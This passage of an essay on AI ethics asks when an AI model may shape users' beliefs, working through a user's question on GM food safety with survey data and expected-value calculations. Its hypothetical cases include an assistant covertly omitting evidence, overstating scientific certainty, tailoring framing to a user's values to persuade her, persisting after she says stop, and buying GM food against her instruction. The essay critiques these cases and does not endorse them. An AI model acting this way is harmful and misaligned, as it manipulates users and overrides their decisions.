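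Choosing one assistant over another is a better sign of consent than ticking a box, but people choose assistants for many reasons. Someone who picks Claude because it writes good code has expressed no opinion about how it handles political questions. An employer or school may also make the choice for the user. Switching may mean giving up saved conversations and familiar habits, and the alternatives may handle the question that concerns the user in much the same way. Companies can also withdraw an option, as OpenAI did when it removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT in February 2026, although some users preferred it.

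Marchal and colleagues suggest a "marketplace of epistemic models", in which people would choose systems according to how those systems treat knowledge. For example, one assistant might challenge its users' assumptions, while another might answer only what they asked. The marketplace would need clear labels, standards that outsiders can audit, and independent tests of competence. A person who compared the labels and chose freely would come much closer to giving valid consent than someone who had accepted terms of service.

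But a market could satisfy the consent-based defence and still fail the truth-based one. Imagine 1,000 people who share one assistant. The 700 who trust experts reach an average credence of 0.85 in the true answer to a question, and the 300 who don't reach 0.5. If those 300 move to an assistant whose answers reflect their doubts and their credence drops to 0.35, the average across all 1,000 falls from about 0.75 to 0.70. Nobody has treated them paternalistically, because they chose the assistant. Independent testers could warn them that it is unreliable, but people who distrust experts may distrust the testers too.

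Companies could also ask for consent inside the product. The first time a user's question rests on a claim the evidence contradicts, the assistant could ask whether she wants it to point out such problems in future. Her answer would cover only that practice, and she could change it later. If the assistant asked about everything, people would click through the questions as they do through terms of service, so it should ask only about the practices that matter most to users. OpenAI already tells its models to be forthright about anything a reasonable user might find "surprising or consequential", and companies could use the same standard to decide which practices need the user's agreement.

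## An assistant asked whether genetically modified food is safe

Whether an assistant needs a user's agreement depends on how it handles the user's question. Suppose Nora asks whether genetically modified (GM) food is safe to eat. GM food comes from plants or animals whose DNA scientists have changed directly, for instance by adding a gene that makes a crop resist insects. Her question tests the two defences well because scientists largely agree on the answer but much of the public doesn't accept it.

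### What scientists and the public think

*Genetically Modified and Gene-Edited Organisms*, a recent review, describes a scientific consensus that food from the GM crops now available is no riskier to human health than conventional food, which carries risks of its own. Scientists also agree that each new GM food needs its own tests before it goes on sale, so the consensus doesn't cover future products. Some scientists and campaign groups, including Greenpeace, want those tests to be stricter.

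In the latest American survey, of more than 1,200 adults in February 2026, about 37 percent agreed that GM food is safe, including 33 percent of retired people and 39 percent of everyone else (Balagtas, Hubbell and colleagues, 2026, *Consumer Food Insights*). Some of the others may have no opinion rather than think it dangerous. In the same survey, 24 percent of retired people and 31 percent of the rest agreed that food with deoxyribonucleic acid is unsafe. That is the full name of DNA, which nearly all food contains, so some people were probably reacting to a technical phrase and may have no firm view on genetic modification either.

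In older surveys, the share of Americans who thought GM food was worse for people's health than other food rose from 39 percent in 2016 to 49 percent in 2018, and Pew Research Center found that the rise came mainly from people who knew little science. By October 2019 the share was 51 percent, according to Genetic Literacy Project's *51% of Americans say GMO-derived food is unhealthy* (2020). Phillips (2025), in *As Harvest Season Meets Holiday Tables*, reported that 20 percent of Americans viewed biotechnology in food production favourably and 37 percent unfavourably. The share who said they knew too little to judge had fallen from 25 to 15 percent since 2016, so people feel better informed but haven't become more favourable.

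Opinion elsewhere is at least as sceptical. Genetic Literacy Project's *Trust in scientists high globally, Pew survey finds* describes an international survey in which the median share of people who considered GM food safe was 13 percent, and majorities in eight countries called it unsafe. But people can think GM food is unsafe without worrying about it much. In *Special Eurobarometer 103.3 Food safety* (2025), a survey for EFSA, the European Union's food safety agency, only 6 percent mentioned genetic modification unprompted when asked what concerned them most about food. When interviewers showed people the food safety topics they had heard of and let them pick up to five, 25 percent chose GM ingredients.

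Many people also don't know what scientists think about GM food. In 2016 the US National Academies of Sciences, Engineering and Medicine reported no substantiated evidence that it is unsafe, but fewer than one in five Americans had heard of the report, according to Genetic Literacy Project's *Majority of Americans still unaware of scientific consensus* (2016). WILL's *Americans Don’t Trust Scientists’ Take On Food Issues* reports that just over half thought that half of scientists or fewer considered GM food safe. A plain statement of the consensus would therefore tell many users something they didn't know.

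### Safe to eat, or right to grow?

The consensus on food safety doesn't settle whether farmers should grow GM crops, whether shops should label them or whether companies should be able to patent them. Flynn (2026), in *The Sunday Edition*, reports that the US Department of Agriculture asked for public comments on deregulating a soybean engineered to control certain caterpillars. Someone could be happy to eat that soybean and still oppose growing it. *Enhancing quality and climate resilient traits in vegetatively propagated polyploids*, a review of crop engineering, lists concerns unrelated to food safety. Genes may spread to wild plants, weeds may become resistant to herbicides, and farmers may come to depend on companies for their seed. Some people also believe that altering an organism's genes interferes with God's creation, which toxicity tests can't confirm or refute.

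Labelling is a separate question. *The dilemma of food genetics and improvement* contrasts the European Union's strict labelling rules with American rules, which let a company disclose GM ingredients through a QR code, a symbol or text. Someone who thinks GM food is perfectly safe might still favour clear labels so that people with religious objections can avoid it.

Biologists can investigate the factual parts of these policy questions, such as how quickly resistant weeds spread, but they have no special authority on how much a farmer's independence is worth. If the assistant let Nora think that the safety findings had settled the whole debate, she would gain a false belief about farming policy along with a true one about her dinner. The assistant could prevent this by saying that its answer is only about eating GM food.

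### Seven things the assistant might do

Suppose the assistant knows of a study, invented for this example, in which rats that ate GM maize developed more tumours than other rats. The experiment used so few animals that chance could explain the difference. The verdicts in the table assume that Nora is a competent adult and that GM food is as safe as the consensus holds.

| What the assistant does | Is it interference? | Truth-based defence | Consent-based defence |
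|---|---|---|---|
| States the consensus and gives reasons | No | Permits it | Permits it |
| Gives the weak study little space | No, if she can easily learn more | Permits it | Permits it |
| Omits the study so that it won't mislead her | Yes | Only with strong evidence of a gain | Only if she has agreed |
| Overstates how certain scientists are | Yes | Very rarely | Forbids it |
| Fits the framing to her values without saying so | Often, though usually slight | If it creates no false beliefs | Only if she wouldn't object to the method |
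| Raises the subject unasked | Slight | If it bears on something she is trying to do | Permits one brief offer |
| Persists after she says stop | Yes | Almost never | Forbids it |

#### Stating the consensus and summarising the evidence

An accurate answer to Nora's question needs neither defence. The reasons for the answer matter as much as the answer itself, because many people no longer accept official assurances without question. Saad (2026), in *Americans' Confidence in Food Safety Drops to New Low*, reports that Americans' confidence in the government to keep food safe is the lowest the polling company Gallup has recorded. Telling Nora only that regulators have approved GM food may therefore achieve little.

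The assistant could explain that people have eaten GM soybeans widely for years without any evidence of harm. This evidence is weaker than it sounds, because a small rise in a common disease would be hard to notice, so the assistant should also describe how scientists test individual foods. It should mention who carried out and paid for the research. In the European survey, summarised in EFSA's *2025 Eurobarometer on Food Safety in the EU* (2025), 84 percent of people trusted university and publicly funded scientists on food risks, 66 percent trusted scientists in private industry, and 49 percent trusted food companies.

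Giving the rat study one sentence isn't interference either, as long as the answer is a representative summary of the evidence. The sentence should include what the study found, why other scientists don't rely on it, and enough detail for Nora to look it up. The right amount of space also depends on her question. If she asks whether any study has ever found harm, the answer should focus on the rat study and its faults. Both defences permit this kind of selection, because it leaves her with an accurate picture and because somebody who asks a short question expects a short answer.

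#### Leaving the study out

The assistant is interfering if it leaves out the rat study because it expects Nora to take the study too seriously, but not if it only wants to keep the answer short. If she asks whether any such study exists and the assistant says no, it is lying.

Omitting the rat study might achieve little, as an example with invented numbers shows. Nora starts with a credence of 0.40 that the GM food on sale is as safe as conventional food. An open answer, which describes the study and its faults, raises her credence to 0.65. An answer that omits the study raises it to 0.70. Most of the improvement comes from answering her at all, and the omission adds only 0.05.

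The assistant would presumably treat other topics the same way whenever it considered them settled. Suppose it is right on 95 percent of them. On the rest, the evidence it omits is what could have warned the user, and omission leaves her credence in the truth 0.30 lower than an open answer would. The expected gain from omission is

0.95 × 0.05 − 0.05 × 0.30 = 0.0475 − 0.0150 = 0.0325.

Omission still produces a gain of 0.0325, but users might find out about it. Suppose a user has a 10 percent chance of discovering the omission and then trusting the assistant less about everything else. If her credence in the truth falls by 0.02 on each of 20 other questions, she loses 0.40 in total. The risk of discovery therefore reduces the gain by 0.10 × 0.40 = 0.04 on average, leaving a loss of 0.0075.

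Fairly small changes to the inputs reverse the result again. The last column of the next table gives the value of each input at which omission becomes the better option, with the other inputs unchanged.

| Input | Value in the example | Omission pays if it is |
|---|---|---|
| Share of topics on which the assistant is right | 95% | above about 97% |
| Gain from omission when it is right | 0.05 | above about 0.058 |
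| Loss from omission when it is wrong | 0.30 | below 0.15 |
| Chance of discovery | 10% | below about 8% |
| Loss after discovery | 0.40 | below 0.325 |

Nobody knows any of these numbers well enough to tell whether omission by a real assistant would make beliefs more or less accurate on average, so omission fails Ahlstrom-Vij's burden-of-proof condition. If the chance of discovery is above 12.5 percent, omission makes beliefs less accurate on average even if the assistant is never wrong.

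A defender could limit omission to GM food, on which the assistant is presumably more reliable than on the average topic. If the assistant is right about it 99 percent of the time, omission gains 0.0065 even after allowing for discovery. But the company or the assistant has to decide which topics are settled enough for omission, and whichever decides would probably be just as confident about the topics it had wrong.

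The comparison also depends on how good the open answer is. If a clearer explanation of the rat study's faults raised Nora's credence to 0.68, the gain from omitting the study would be only 0.02 when the assistant was right. The expected gain would be 0.004, even if nobody discovered the omission. Improving the explanation is therefore a better use of a company's effort than hiding the study.

Omission may also damage Nora's beliefs about a different question, which is the problem of spillovers. Suppose the study also compared maize sprayed with glyphosate, a weedkiller that many GM crops can tolerate, with unsprayed maize. The Annenberg Public Policy Center found that two-thirds of Americans favour banning glyphosate on American crops, although many are uncertain about its health effects. If Nora is deciding whether to support a ban, she may want to see the spraying results, even if the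 study proves little about genetic modification. A loss of more than 0.05 on the glyphosate question would outweigh her gain on the question of GM safety.

Under the consent-based defence, the assistant should ask Nora, just as the health ministry could have asked Ruth. The assistant could offer a setting that leaves out studies most specialists consider unreliable, and many people might choose it to save time.

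#### Sounding surer than the evidence allows

The assistant could include the rat study but add that GM food is completely safe and that no scientist disagrees. This is interference, because it gives Nora a false idea of how to weigh the evidence. It might well bring her credence closer to 1 on the question she asked. But she would also conclude that GM foods not yet on the market are safe, when scientists insist on testing each one. If a future product failed its tests, she would have reason to doubt what the assistant had told her about the others.

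The truth-based defence could permit overstatement only if these effects were negligible, and a company would have trouble showing that. The consent-based defence rules it out more simply. Someone who asks whether a food is safe usually wants to know how sure the experts are, because she may be deciding what to feed a child. She might prefer a short, firm answer to a paragraph of caveats, but the assistant can give her one without exaggerating, such as "Scientists have found no evidence that the GM foods on sale are riskier than other foods."

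#### Fitting the answer to Nora's values

Suppose the assistant remembers from earlier conversations that Nora cares about wildlife, and begins its answer by saying that some insect-resistant crops let farmers spray less insecticide. This may be true, and it makes the conclusion more welcome to her, but it isn't evidence about whether the food is safe to eat. For a user who distrusts regulation, the assistant might instead begin with farmers' freedom to choose their seed.

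Tailoring an answer is often harmless. A farmer and a ten-year-old need different words, and using words each can understand helps them weigh the evidence. The assistant starts to interfere when it picks a consideration because it is likely to persuade this particular person. A single phrase usually has too little effect to count as interference. But Marchal and colleagues expect assistants to remember users' preferences over long periods and continually adapt to them, and many small adjustments could add up to a significant influence. These adjustments are also harder to notice than an advertising campaign, because each user sees a different version and has nothing to compare it with.

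The truth-based defence can justify this framing if it gets Nora to consider evidence she would otherwise have dismissed and leaves her with no false impression. The second condition is hard to meet, because after hearing about insecticide she might assume that GM crops are good for wildlife in general and never learn about the weeds that herbicides no longer kill.

The consent-based defence depends on whether Nora would object if she learned what the assistant was doing. She probably wouldn't mind an example from gardening, but she might well object to learning that it had used her love of wildlife to win her over on a question about food. The assistant can avoid the problem by telling her what it is doing: "You've mentioned wildlife before, so I'll add something about insecticides, which is a separate question from food safety." This adds one sentence, and in the conspiracy experiments,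 telling people about a chatbot's aim made little difference to its effect.

#### Speaking up unasked

Suppose that Nora asks only for a tofu recipe, and the assistant adds that most soybeans are genetically modified and perfectly safe. She can skip the remark, so the interference is slight, but it still directs her attention to something she didn't ask about. The gain in true belief may also be slight. WILL reports that in Pew's 2016 survey, 46 percent of Americans said they cared not too much or not at all about GM food. Goldman and Ahlstrom-Vij would see little benefit in correcting people on a question that doesn't interest them.

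The people who care most about GM food are the most likely to disagree with scientists. About 16 percent of Americans cared a great deal, and three-quarters of them thought GM food was bad for people's health. They would be more interested in an accurate remark, but also more likely to resent it.

The assistant has a better reason to speak when the fact bears on something Nora is trying to do. If she asks for help with a tight food budget and says she pays extra for non-GM baby food because the ordinary kind is dangerous, ignoring the mistake would serve her poorly. But if someone merely buys non-GM food, the assistant should find out what that person wants before correcting them. Phillips reports that 30 percent of Americans look for "non-GMO" labels, and some may be thinking about seed companies or their religion. A brief offer, such as "Would it help to know what research says about the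 safety of the cheaper brands?", satisfies both defences.

This will matter more as assistants become more active. Marchal and colleagues describe future systems that anticipate what users need without being asked. An assistant that plans the week's meals and does the shopping would have dozens of occasions to mention GM food. It could also act on its own view without telling the user, by putting the cheaper GM product in the basket. If Nora had told it to avoid GM food, doing this would override her decision about what to eat as well as her beliefs.

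#### Refusing to stop

If Nora says that she doesn't want to discuss GM food and the assistant carries on, it is interfering. She has refused, so the company can't appeal to what she would have agreed to. The truth-based defence could in principle still justify carrying on if another round of argument made her beliefs more accurate. But she can close the window and take her questions about GM food and everything else to a less reliable source next time. A company would need good evidence that persistence did more than drive people away.

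Her refusal doesn't oblige the assistant to agree with her. If she asks a month later whether GM maize causes cancer, the assistant should give the same accurate answer as before. If she asks for help with a leaflet telling her neighbours that GM maize causes cancer, the assistant may object to the claim, because the neighbours haven't refused anything and the leaflet could mislead them.

### What a billion users change

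If omission improved each user's beliefs by 0.0325 on average, as in the worked example, the total benefit would be larger with a billion users. Scale alone wouldn't turn that gain into a loss, but it matters because it changes the numbers that go into the calculation.

Having many users makes discovery far more likely. If each user has a one-in-a-million chance of noticing that the assistant leaves out contrary studies, about a thousand out of a billion will notice, and any of them can show everyone else a screenshot. With a 50 percent chance that users find out, the expected gain of 0.0325 becomes an expected loss of about 0.17.

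Scale also changes how mistakes are distributed. Suppose a thousand human advisers make up their minds independently, and each is right on 95 percent of topics. On a typical topic about 950 of them are right, so their clients can compare notes, and a majority vote would nearly always be right. If one assistant that is also right on 95 percent of topics replaced them, people's beliefs would be equally accurate on average. But on one topic in twenty, everyone who trusts the assistant would make the same mistake, and a majority vote would be wrong too. Real advisers aren't fully independent, since many read the same textbooks, but they differ more than copies of one system do.

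An average of individual credences, such as Goldman's measure, misses this difference. A defender of the truth-based view can account for it by also asking how quickly a society would correct a mistake. Open answers allow much faster correction. If ten million people ask about GM food and one in a thousand looks up the rat study, ten thousand people will have read it, and some of them may be able to tell if the assistant has misjudged it. If the assistant omits the study, it loses these readers' checks on its judgment.

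Independent checks on an AI's answers may be getting scarcer. Marchal and colleagues cite an estimate that AI writes at least part of about 9 percent of American news articles, so a user who checks an answer against the news may be comparing one AI system's output with another's. They also warn that human critical review of AI systems could become obsolete.

The company's power also grows with its audience, which weakens its claim to legitimacy by Goldman's standards. A teacher who leaves out the rat study affects one class, whose pupils will have other teachers, while a company that leaves it out of every answer affects much of what the public knows about the subject. A seed company would have a strong interest in which studies were left out, and the assistant's company could later use the same instruction to hide a sound study. Outside testers could guard against this by asking the same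 question from accounts with different histories and comparing the answers, if the company let them publish what they found.

A practice acceptable in a teacher or a friend may therefore be unacceptable in an assistant. Stating the consensus and summarising the evidence are still easy to justify at an assistant's larger scale, because users can see what it is doing and check it. Unannounced framing is harder to justify at that scale, since nobody can see the whole pattern.

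### Vaccines, nuclear power and evolution

#### Vaccines

Medical researchers overwhelmingly regard routine childhood vaccines as safe and effective. Unlike a mistake about GM food, a parent's mistake about the measles vaccine can make other people's children ill. A company could therefore defend stronger measures as protection for others, as Facebook might defend Click-Gap, but only if it could show that the measures prevented illness.

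An assistant has a good reason to raise vaccination with a parent who is planning her baby's first year, because vaccination protects others. That doesn't make it safe to leave out the rare side effects. A parent whose child suffered one after the assistant hadn't mentioned the risk would have a strong complaint. Other parents would hear of it, and some might then refuse vaccines they would otherwise have accepted.

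An assistant also has to decide who speaks for the experts. Genetic Literacy Project's *26% and far worse than during COVID* (2026) reports that only 26 percent of Americans think the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, the main US public health agency, is doing an excellent or good job, the lowest rating Gallup has recorded. SSRS's *Americans more confident in career scientists at U.S. health agencies than leaders* (2026) describes a survey of 1,650 adults in which people had more confidence in US health agencies' career scientists than in their leaders, and more in professional associations than in the agencies. If an agency's leaders depart from the research, its official position no longer represents the consensus. The assistant should go by the research and say where the agency differs.

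The Harvard T.H. Chan School of Public Health (2026) found that the loss of trust in federal health agencies divides Americans sharply by party. It calls for efforts to reach agreement on the evidence even when the parties disagree about policy. An assistant can help by treating a vaccine's safety separately from whether schools should require it.

#### Nuclear power

"Is nuclear power safe?" is harder to answer than Nora's question because it mixes facts with values. Energy researchers broadly agree that nuclear power has caused far fewer deaths per unit of electricity than coal, mostly because burning coal pollutes the air. But someone can accept this and still think a small chance of a terrible accident is worse than a steady number of deaths from pollution, or object to leaving radioactive waste for future generations. Engineers' training helps them estimate how likely a leak is, but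 not decide how much risk a town should accept.

The truth-based defence therefore covers only part of the question. An assistant can correct someone who thinks a reactor can explode like a nuclear bomb, because that is a mistake about physics. If it framed the subject so that she cared less about rare disasters, it would be changing her values, and no gain in accuracy could justify that. It would do better to compare nuclear power with coal, gas and wind, say which parts of the disagreement are about facts, and let her weigh the options.

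#### Evolution

Biologists have no serious doubt that humans evolved from earlier species. If the truth-based defence depended only on how sure the experts are, it would be strongest here. But an error about human origins seldom endangers anyone else, and many people who reject evolution do so because of their faith, which may be among their deepest commitments. Enoch's concern for nonalienation then counts heavily against trying to change their minds without their agreement. Claiming that they would consent if better informed would amount to imagining them with a different religion.

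She can still ask. If she wants to know why biologists accept evolution, the assistant should explain the fossil and genetic evidence as fully as it would for anyone else, because softening it would treat her as unable to cope with the answer. It could add that many religious people accept evolution, which may matter to her, but it shouldn't tell her that her own faith permits this, since that is a question for her and her church. If she only needs to pass a biology exam, the assistant can teach her what the theory claims and how biologists support it, and let her decide what she believes.
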